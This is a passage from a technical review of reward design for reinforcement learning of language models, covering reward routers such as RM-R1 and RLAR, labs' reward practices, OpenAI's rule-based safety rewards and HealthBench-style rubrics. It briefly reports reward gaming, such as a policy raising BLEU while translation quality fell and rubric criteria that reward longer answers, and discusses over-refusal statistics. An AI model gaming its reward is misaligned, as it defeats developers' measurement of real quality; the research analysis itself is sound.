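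Adding the classification step also changes two things at once, because the judge now labels the task and solves reasoning problems before comparing answers. A judge told to solve any problem that has a solution might improve as much without labeling the task.

Results from some variants of RM-R1 are weak evidence for this. These variants start from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and the instructions that Chen, Li and colleagues print for them ask only for a comparison and a verdict, without classifying the task or writing criteria. The largest variant has the best average over three benchmarks, at 81.5%, against 81.2% for the version that classifies. It scores 91.8% on the math questions of one benchmark, against 80.2% for the classifying version, but only 69.8% against 73.0% on RMB, which covers more everyday requests. A model that reasons well may solve a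 math problem before judging the answers without being told to, while written criteria may help more with everyday requests. But the two judges started from different models, which alone could explain the differences in their scores.

RM-R1 is awkward to use as a reward in GRPO because it can only compare two answers. *R3* (2025), which presents a rival family of reward models, notes that RM-R1 doesn't support scores for single answers or yes-or-no verdicts. Comparing every pair in a group would take a long chain of reasoning for each pair. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest having the judge work on one batch while the policy writes the next. Each training step would then take only as long as the slower of the two, though the total amount of computation would stay the same.

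### A router that builds its own tools

RM-R1 has two ways to judge and has to fit every prompt to one of them. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, gave the router the ability to add new reward functions during training. It keeps a library of reward tools, which at first contains one general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. By default OpenAI's GPT-5 does the work, in four steps:

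1. Check the library. The router reads the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether any existing tool can score the answer.
2. If a tool fits, select it by matching the task with the tools' written descriptions.
3. If none fits, build one. For tasks that depend on meaning or taste, an agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of models, for a suitable reward model with at most 10 billion parameters, downloads it and writes the code to run it. For tasks with objective answers, another agent plans up to five checks and writes the best one as a Python program.
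4. Verify the new tool, and add it to the library only if it passes.

The agents name each task in up to three words of their own, such as "English-French Translation". The program for a math task extracts the final answer and compares numbers, the one for a coding task runs tests, and the one for a translation task may compute a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

The agents wrote 118 programs, of which 112 ran without errors. They found 21 reward models and could use 10. Of the other 11, six were the wrong kind of model, three had poor documentation and two were too large.

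The verification is fairly weak. For a program, the system analyzes the code and runs it on a small made-up example to see that it returns a number, so a program that is too strict or too lenient could easily pass. For a downloaded model, the system compares the tool's description with documentation written by the model's makers. Feng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the documentation may be out of date and that someone could write it to mislead the router.

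The router is also limited by which reward models exist. When the agent finds no specialized reward model for an instruction, RLAR falls back on its general one. Of these instructions, 91% were requests for an essay or for missing text in a passage. The search for a specialized model therefore fails most often on open-ended writing, where a program is also least able to help.

### How well the router chooses

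Feng, Wang and colleagues tested the choice of reward model separately, on 400 items from RewardBench 2. Each item has one good answer and three worse ones. The router received each item's prompt and answers, along with descriptions of 50 leading reward models, and had to select the model most likely to identify the good answer.

With GPT-5.1 as the router, the chosen model passed 90.44% of the items. The best single model passed 87.19%, and a random choice for each item passed 78.39%. A perfect router would have reached 93.47%, because none of the 50 models passed the remaining items. GPT-5.1 closed about half the gap between the best single model and perfect routing, a gain of only 13 items, mainly on math, precise instructions and factual accuracy. With the older GPT-4o as the router, the pass rate was 88.19%, only about four items more than the best single model.

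The test has a peculiarity that makes it a poor guide to training. A model passes if the good answer receives more than half of the total after the scores go through a softmax, which turns each score s into e^s and divides by the sum. If the three worse answers all score 0 and the good one scores d, the model passes when

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+3}>\frac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d>\ln 3\approx 1.1$$

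A model that scores the good answer 1 and the others 0 ranks the good answer first but still fails the item. In GRPO, it would do as well as a model that scores them 10 and 0. Some of the router's success may therefore come from picking models with widely spread scores. The pass rule may also partly explain why averaging the scores of all 50 models passed only 51.51% of items, since averaging can shrink the good answer's lead.

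### Training with a router, and a puzzle

Feng, Wang and colleagues then trained two models for 80 steps on a mixture of math, programming, translation and conversation. They compared RLAR with single reward models, with GPT-5 as a judge for everything, and with rewards they chose by hand for each task. The hand-chosen reward for math required an exact match of the number, and the one for programming required passing the tests. For translation, the reward was half BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and half the score from Seed-X, a translation reward model. For conversation, it was the score from the Skywork model. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

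| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 37.81 | 29.12 |
| Skywork-Llama for everything | 23.47 | 29.25 |
| Seed-X for everything | 17.29 | 35.14 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.89 | 45.85 |
| Hand-chosen for each task | 33.56 | 44.40 |
| RLAR | 41.73 | 47.16 |

RLAR had the highest average score with both models. A full run used 23.7 million GPT-5 tokens and 72 GPU hours, compared with about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU hours for the GPT-5 judge. The choice of tool also seems to matter, because scores fell on almost every test when a random tool replaced the router's choice.

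Llama's average score fell 4.25 points after training on the hand-chosen rewards, which is puzzling because they are the rewards a sensible developer would pick. Nearly three quarters of the loss came from the two main math benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the score fell from 60.5 to 42.4, even though the training reward was the same exact-match test used to score the benchmark. With Qwen, the same rewards gave the best GSM8K score of all, 95.3, so a badly chosen math reward can't explain both results.

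One possible explanation is that the tasks interfered with each other. Llama's average answer length fell by half, from 153 to 77. Short answers suit translation, but a model that also answers math problems briefly may skip steps it needs. The translation reward also had a separate problem. On one benchmark, BLEU rose by 5.6 points while GPT-5's rating of the same translations fell by 6.6, so the policy had learned to match the reference's words at the expense of quality. If interference is the cause, a developer can pick a reasonable reward for each task and still get a bad result from training on the tasks together.

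Feng, Wang and colleagues credit RLAR's lead to more thorough checks, with extra test cases and stricter format rules. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, given their log of tool use. Learned reward models handled 96.4% of the calls, although about half the training prompts were math or programming. The Skywork model handled 52.5%, and Seed-X was the main model for translation, so RLAR often relied on the same models as the hand-chosen system. The researchers also write that a significant proportion of samples used a program that matches numbers, which doesn't fit well with the 96.4%. Removing the programs lowered the math and coding scores, so these few checks may have had a large effect, but the researchers don't explain how.

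The size of RLAR's gains also needs careful interpretation. On Llama, more than a third of the 3.92-point gain comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, where the model solved four more problems out of 60. On Qwen, more than a third of the 18-point gain comes from GSM8K, where the score depends heavily on format. GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer after four hash marks, while prompts from Hendrycks-Math, another math set, asked for it in a box. Qwen policies trained with a single scoring model learned to use the box everywhere and scored zero on GSM8K. One of them, trained only with the translation reward model Seed-X, had the best Hendrycks-Math score of any Qwen policy, 72.6 against RLAR's 59.8, but this doesn't show that a translation model is the best judge of math. A simple program can easily catch format failures like these, which is a good reason to send math tasks to one.

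The results don't include any measure of variation between runs. They show that using one reward model for every task can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence that an automatic router chooses better than a person, since the hand-chosen system trailed RLAR by only 2.76 points on Qwen and behaved strangely on Llama.

### Splitting one request between rewards

Many requests need more than one reward function. If a user asks for a touching farewell speech of under 200 words, a program should count the words and a judge should assess the rest. In Weng and colleagues' reward, one language model extracts the checkable requirements from the prompt and writes programs to check them, and another scores everything else. The router then identifies which parts of a request a program can check, instead of assigning the whole request to a category.

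For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model trained, gains on the five benchmarks ranged from 3.1 to 20.4 points and averaged 8.7. The largest gain accounts for almost half of that average, so the benefit varies considerably with the kind of task.

### What laboratories say they do

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe a similar division of labor.

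| System | If a program can check the answer | For open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rules and test cases | Reward model |
| Qwen3 | Rules | Reward model trained on human preferences |
| Kimi K2 | Known solutions and unit tests | The model judges its own answers with rubrics |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rules | Generative reward model with a rubric for each prompt |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | The policy itself as generative reward model, with rubrics |

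Qwen3's general reinforcement learning stage covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Alibaba uses rules, a reward model, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compares answers with a reference to avoid rejecting correct ones for their wording. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mix for image tasks, such as reading clocks and describing pictures. Rules score answers to questions with a definite solution, and judges compare more open answers with a reference.

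Moonshot AI gives math and competition programming as typical tasks with checkable answers, and writing a research report as a typical task without them. For subjective tasks, Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using internal rubrics, according to the reading notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). This removes the need for a separate reward model, but a model that misses an error when writing may also miss it when judging.

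DeepSeek's approach to open-ended tasks has changed most. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it combined reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in one stage of reinforcement learning. Rules scored the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, and additional reward terms discouraged excessive length and kept the language consistent. A generative reward model scored responses to general requests. For DeepSeek-V4, the company stopped using reward models that return only a number. Instead, the policy judges answers itself, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs few human annotations, but it does not compare the method with a separate judge.

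*DeepSeek-V4* also moves the routing to a different place. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialists, each with prompts and rewards for its own field. It then trained the final model to imitate them, in place of the mixed stage of reinforcement learning. The final model writes an answer, the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given to each next token, and training reduces the loss

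$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Here π_θ is the final model, π_{E_i} is specialist i and w_i is that specialist's weight. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the final model's probabilities are from the specialist's and is zero when they are identical. The final model should learn from the math specialist on a math problem, so something still has to match prompts with fields, but the match now selects a teacher instead of a reward. A wrong match probably does less harm here, because a model that imitates the wrong specialist will at worst answer like that specialist, while a policy trained on the wrong reward can keep increasing it in stranger and stranger ways.

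The Chinese company Z.ai also uses different criteria for different kinds of data. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the criteria for chat and role-playing in Z.ai's GLM-5 include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that companies often document such practices only partly.

Alibaba doesn't list the criteria for its 20 or more tasks. DeepSeek doesn't say who or what writes the rubric for each prompt, how many criteria it has or how the scores become a reward. Neither company reports how it sorts prompts or how often the sorting is wrong. They may not need a classifier, because a developer who collects math problems from one source and chat requests from another already has a label for each prompt. These labels take little work and are mostly right, but a chat collection can contain math problems,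 which would go to the chat judge without anyone noticing.

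## Criteria written by people for each type of task

OpenAI has published two sets of criteria written by people, one for unsafe requests and one for medical conversations. The criteria for unsafe requests were used as a reward from the start, while the medical criteria began as a test, and other researchers later adapted their format for training.

### Rules for refusing and complying

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives a technical account of the method and is an early example of all four steps, from classifying the request to computing a single reward.

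The classification covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Each area is divided into several categories, each with a desired response type. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A message from someone who wants to end their life calls for a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods. A request to summarize the history of a hate movement calls for compliance, because the request is legitimate even though the topic is sensitive.

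The criteria are 21 yes-or-no statements about the answer, called propositions, such as "contains judgmental language". The response type determines which of them are desirable. Encouraging the user to see a professional is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one, where OpenAI wants nothing beyond the refusal.

A judge reads the answer and replies "yes" or "no" to each proposition, and its probability of saying "yes" becomes a score. Mu and colleagues also combine these probabilities into five overall classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". Depending on the response type, this gives 18 to 23 scores in all. The reward for answer c to prompt p is

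$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{help}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where R_help comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is score i and w_i is its weight.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. The right order was known in advance because the model wrote each answer to a specification. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, the loss is

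$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{total}}(p,b)-R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\big)$$

so the weights have to give the better answer a lead of at least 1.

Suppose a user asks for malware. The helpfulness model scores a proper refusal at 1 and working malware at 3, so the loss without any rules is 3. Rules then add a weight of 2 for "refuses" and −2 for "contains disallowed content". If the judge's probabilities for the two criteria are 0.95 and 0.02 for the refusal, the refusal's total score is 2.86. If they are 0.05 and 0.90 for the malware, the malware's total is 1.30. The refusal now scores 1.56 higher than the malware, and the loss is zero.

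The weights therefore grow only until the rules can overrule the helpfulness model where necessary. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type would have been enough. People labeled only 518 answers, which Mu and colleagues used to refine the judge's instructions. However, the judge had to be a large model. On those answers, OpenAI's largest model in the study judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a model trained with about 0.5% as much computation.

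### Results against human ratings

Mu and colleagues trained three policies with PPO. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from annotators' ratings of safety-related answers, and the third used the rule-based reward instead of those ratings. Researchers then judged the answers without knowing which policy produced them.

| Training data or reward | Answers without disallowed content (%) | Acceptable requests not refused (%) | F1 |
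|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives equal weight to avoiding needless refusals and avoiding unsafe answers. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chats, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged 1.2% of that policy's answers, compared with 4.8% for the policy trained with rule-based rewards and 14.3% for the one trained on helpfulness data alone.

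The policy trained on human ratings was cautious partly because of how OpenAI had collected the ratings. The first version refused every acceptable request in the evaluation. Only a third of the acceptable prompts in its training data included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model was trained on too few examples of wrong refusals. The researchers added more such examples and retrained the baseline. With rules, the reward penalizes needless refusals directly, so the instruction doesn't have to be inferred from examples.

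The rules still depend on assigning each prompt the right response type. Mu and colleagues labeled their training prompts automatically, and people agreed with 85% of the "comply" labels, 90% of the "hard refusal" labels and 96% of the "soft refusal" labels. If a prompt is wrongly labeled "comply", the fitted weights favor answering it over refusing.

### When the prompt doesn't reveal the right response

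In some cases even a perfect classifier can't determine the right type of response. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from 25 meters away. The user might be preparing a firework display or building a bomb. OpenAI's o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full. When the researchers reworded the request to sound more suspicious, o3 refused to give the same information.

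For GPT-5, OpenAI rewarded the answer instead of the choice between complying and refusing. One model scores the answer's safety from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a refusal can receive a high reward if it offers useful alternatives. GPT-5's answer to the firework question gave no currents or resistances but suggested certified firing systems and the manufacturer's data sheets.

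OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents its method as the next step after rule-based rewards. Each prompt still belongs to a safety category, which determines the written standard for the safety score but no longer determines whether the model should refuse. In a comparison where only the safety training differed, the new method produced safer answers when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe answers when it was obvious.

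### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

In 2025, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that models generated some of the conversations and people wrote others to expose weaknesses. The 262 participating physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do.

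HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, each describing a situation, such as a possible emergency or a question with missing information. It groups its criteria by axis, which is the quality that a criterion measures and so corresponds to a dimension. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a UK government version of the test, reports that 39% of the criteria measure completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

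HealthBench uses these groups mainly to break down the results, whereas Auto-J uses its scenarios to select the criteria. Most HealthBench rubrics are therefore specific to one prompt, but 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians validated, recur across conversations of the same kind.

A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. If m_j is 1 when it meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and p_j is the number of points, the score is

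$$S=\frac{\sum_j p_j\,m_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j}$$

Inspect Evals gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and asks about starting insulin. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for made-up clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

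The positive points add up to 22. An answer that covers everything except her fear scores 16/22, or 0.73. If it also invents a side effect, it scores 8/22, or 0.36. An answer that invents a side effect and otherwise only explains why she needs insulin scores −3/22, or −0.14. HealthBench allows individual answers to score below 0 and limits only the average to between 0 and 1.

### From test to reward

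Developers who want to train on criteria like these must decide whether to keep negative scores, a choice that hardly matters in a test. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a training method for hospital decisions, uses the same formula but limits every score to the range from 0 to 1. The answer that scored −0.14 then gets 0, the same as an empty answer. An answer that invents a side effect, is too technical and does nothing useful also gets 0 instead of −0.45. If these three answers were the whole group, their equal scores would give GRPO no training signal, even though the empty answer is harmless and the other two are not. Once a policy's answers mostly score above zero, the limit makes little difference.

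Training on HealthBench's conversations would also spoil it as a test, because the policy would already have seen the questions. *ClinAlign* (2026) avoids this by training on physician-revised rubrics for other questions and keeping HealthBench for evaluation. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) keeps HealthBench's scale from −10 to 10 but has a model write new criteria, with −8 to −10 reserved for potentially life-threatening errors. CLR-voyance encourages the model that writes its rubrics to reuse 34 criteria inspired by HealthBench's consensus set. A policy trained on those criteria would probably do better on HealthBench than on a medical test with different standards.

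The physicians' criteria also cover more than physicians usually write. Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench, while those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48. Because 39% of the criteria concern completeness, a long answer has more chances to earn points. This is tolerable in a test, but a policy trained on such criteria is likely to learn to write longer answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases from clinicians and adjusts scores for length.

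### Turning a few expert judgments into a reward

Writing criteria for every conversation takes a lot of expert time. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard tried using much less. They trained a small Qwen model to turn users' questions into better search queries, which a fixed search system then used to look for passages containing the answer.

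They wanted a dense reward, one that distinguishes many degrees of quality, because a binary reward often gives a whole group of answers the same score. If each query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all G queries in a group get the same reward is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

With p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 43%.

Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries from 0 to 2 by whether the search results answered the question. They explained their grades on four points, which became the criteria: keeping the user's intent (weight 0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, single-line query (0.15). A judge scores each criterion 0, 1 or 2. Halving these scores and taking their weighted sum gives R_expert, and the full reward is

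$$R=a\,R_{\text{retrieval}}+(1-a)\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

R_retrieval rises when more of the top passages contain the answer and when those passages rank higher. It falls if the query drops words from the question or is badly formed. Bansal and colleagues tried a = 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. The table shows a = 0.85, and its last column shows how often a group of eight queries from the untrained model received different rewards.

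| Method | Answer in top three passages (%) | Groups with different rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the original question | 71.91 | – |
| Rewrite by prompting alone | 67.90 | – |
| Train on hit or miss | 67.96 | 6.5 |
| Train on retrieval in coarse steps (DeepRetrieval) | 68.54 | 17.5 |
| Train on R_retrieval alone | 71.94 | 41.4 |
| Add the expert criteria | 74.00 | 44.6 |

The main reported gain, 6 points, is over the hit-or-miss reward. Searching with the original question beats that reward by 4 points, so the gain over no rewriting is about 2 points. The comparison with the hit-or-miss reward was also uneven, because in the dense-reward runs, but not in the hit-or-miss run, the researchers replaced groups whose rewards were all identical.

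The expert criteria improved the result, probably mostly by changing which queries scored highest in groups whose rewards already differed. Making the reward denser was not the main reason, because R_retrieval alone had already raised the share of useful groups to 41.4% and the criteria added only about 3 points. The criteria also made the policy less dependent on its training conditions. Without them, a policy trained to put answers in the top ten passages scored 2.96 points lower when tested on the top three than a policy trained for the top three. With them, the difference was at most 0.42 points.

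It is harder to tell how much of this came from expertise. The questions came from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset with known answers, and R_retrieval used those answers, even though the method is meant for fields without them. The judge's instructions contained general criteria for search queries, and the researchers intend to replace these criteria with specialist ones in an expert field. They don't report how many experts took part or how often the judge agreed with them. They also didn't test criteria written without experts, which might have worked just as well, since "keep the user's intent" doesn't require specialist knowledge.

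### What shared criteria cover and what specific ones cost

A hundred graded examples can support a few criteria for a whole task type, but many important criteria apply to only one prompt. The best figures come from *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each. In a pilot, most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, since shorter lists missed important content and longer ones included minor details. About 42% of the final criteria apply to a single case, and about 60% apply to 20 cases or fewer. A list shared by a whole task type could therefore supply the remaining 40%, on matters such as communication and safety, but would miss many criteria about specific drugs, doses and test results.

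A physician spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its criteria, depending on difficulty, and another physician spent 2 to 4 hours reviewing them. All 2,500 cases took roughly 35,000 to 40,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues put the cost at about RMB 1.6 million, which is only around RMB 43 ($6) an hour. At $100 an hour, it would be $3.5 million to $4 million. A GRPO run with 32 prompts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1, would go through all the cases in 78 steps.

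OpenAI's safety rules took far less work per prompt because three sets of rules covered all 6,700 prompts. One set can cover a whole type of task when good and bad answers differ in much the same ways across that type, as they do for refusals. OpenAI acknowledges that such rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay, and suggests using them for simple requirements like avoiding slang and relying on human preferences for the rest.

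Even with 30 criteria per case, the lists don't match how physicians answer. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians found that these answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. The answers may have been too brief, or the lists may have included points that a physician would reasonably leave out. The criteria all count equally, so a reward based on them would penalize a missing dose as much as a missing lifestyle tip. The researchers leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

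### When experts disagree

HealthBench's points distinguish serious errors from minor ones, but *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians who set them gave no clear reason for ranking one item above another. It also objects that the criteria are not formally linked to medical evidence. *Position* (2026) partly answers the second objection by checking a later test, HealthBench Professional. Of its 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in an authoritative guideline, 67 had none in the guideline consulted, and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline stated that evidence or consensus was lacking. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers allow for an error rate of up to 3%. The guidelines support the content of the criteria, but the number of points given to each is still a matter of judgment.

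Physicians can also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments on the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases, usually one against one. If two physicians each said "met" at random 77% of the time, the actual overall rate, they would split in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance.

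Strict and lenient graders accounted for little of the disagreement among physicians. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

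Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context (28.0% of cases) than when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). When the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases. Developers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details to their training prompts, though ambiguity and missing context explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the details would also remove the prompts from which a policy learns to ask for them.

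### Criteria that fit the type but not the prompt

In one of OpenAI's experiments, annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline. That number is useful to users in the US, but a policy trained on those rankings would learn to give it to users in other countries too, where it is no help.

The rules of Mu and colleagues deal with this by preferring soft refusals that contain no links or other resources. Their example of an ideal answer tells the user to contact a mental health professional, and they mark down an otherwise similar answer for including the US number. This protects users abroad from a useless number but makes the policy less likely to give Americans a useful one. The same rule has to apply to both because it is set for the response type.

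A better criterion would be "gives a crisis line for the user's country if the conversation reveals it, and otherwise explains how to find one". It could still apply to every soft refusal, but the judge would have to identify the user's country and know whether the number is correct. Someone would also have to foresee the problem before training, and OpenAI noticed it only after annotators had ranked the answers.

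## Criteria generated by a model for each task or prompt

A language model can write a rubric in seconds, whereas the physicians who wrote the ClinConsensus cases spent hours on each case. Weng and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate a rubric for each of 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes. At that speed, a developer can give each training prompt its own criteria. The quality of those criteria depends largely on the information in the generating model's input.

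### What the generator sees

A model can generate criteria from the prompt alone. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), for example, the model first identifies what the user wants and how an answer could seem relevant but still fail. It then writes hard rules, which an acceptable answer can't break, and principles, which an answer can satisfy to varying degrees.

Other generators get more information. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) supplies a reference answer, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) supplies answers of varying quality. DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025), reads the answers it has to judge, as does the generator in *CriticGen* (2026). For agents, *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) starts from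 a description of the task.

| Method | What the generator sees | What it writes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Prompt and task label | Criteria with weights from 1 to 3 | Once per prompt, before training |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Prompt and reference answer | 7 to 20 criteria in four categories of importance | Once per prompt, before training |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Prompt and answers from four models | Yes-or-no questions with weights from 0 to 100 | Once per prompt, before training |
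| Liu and colleagues | Prompt and all the answers to be compared | Principles, then critiques and scores | At every judgment |
| *CriticGen* | Question and one answer | Dimensions with a scale from 0 to 5 | At every judgment |
| Ding | Description of an agent's task | Five weighted dimensions with a scale from 1 to 5 | Once per task type |

When criteria are written before training, every answer is judged by the same standard, and a developer can inspect the criteria and pays to generate them only once. Criteria written for a single answer can address its specific faults, which is useful for feedback but a problem for GRPO, which compares the scores of different answers to the same prompt. If one answer gives a wrong dose, the generator may add a criterion about doses. Another answer that omits the dose may not be scored on that criterion, so the two scores aren't comparable.

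### Turning a reference answer into a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each question. The researchers told the models to write criteria that a reader without expert knowledge could check, and to label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). The rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, close to the minimum of seven.

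One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose is only about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The generator turned this into seven criteria.

| Criterion, shortened | Category | Weight |
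|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.8 |

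These weights, like the scores below, come from an early version of the paper that gives a result for every method.

The researchers computed the reward in two ways. In the explicit variant, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the normalized weighted average of these judgments. In the implicit variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, and the reward is that score rescaled to between 0 and 1.

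They compared both with three simpler rewards. The first was a score from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. The second was a score on the same scale that the judge gave after comparing the answer with the reference. The third used the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt (accurate, complete, concise and useful). GPT-4o-mini was the judge throughout, and the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

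| Reward | Medicine (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Single score, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Single score, with reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four general criteria, weighted sum | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, weighted sum | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o's rubrics, weighted sum | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini's rubrics, single score | 31.1 | 38.6 |
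| GPT-4o's rubrics, single score | 31.9 | 36.6 |

In medicine, the best rubric reward beat the judge without a rubric by 7 points, a relative gain of 28%. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric beat the same baseline by 6.7 points, so most of the benefit probably comes from the information in the reference answer rather than from dividing it into criteria. The science results are less certain. Gunjal and colleagues repeated each evaluation four times but did not repeat the training, and the standard deviation was as high as 5 points.

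A rubric can still be useful if it makes a cheaper judge good enough. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, rubrics raised the trained policy's medical score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score rose only from 24.9% to 25.0%, though the benefit doesn't simply shrink as the judge grows.

### One overall score or a sum

The single score beat the weighted sum in all four comparisons, by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed weights do. That may be right, but the wording of the pitfalls could also explain the difference.

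The paper states that pitfalls describe good behavior, such as avoiding misinformation, so an answer that meets a pitfall earns that pitfall's weight. But the printed instructions tell the generator to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", phrases that describe bad behavior. The bicarbonate rubric follows these instructions.

Suppose Answer A applies the formula to the patient's values and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq, explains why and warns about overcorrection, but shows no calculation. Each answer meets one essential and one important criterion, for 1.7 of the 5.2 available points. If the pitfall criterion works as intended, B gets another 0.8 points for its warning and scores 0.48 to A's 0.33. If the judge takes the criterion's wording literally, A gets the 0.8 points for leaving the warning out, and the scores are reversed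 even though A's advice is dangerous.

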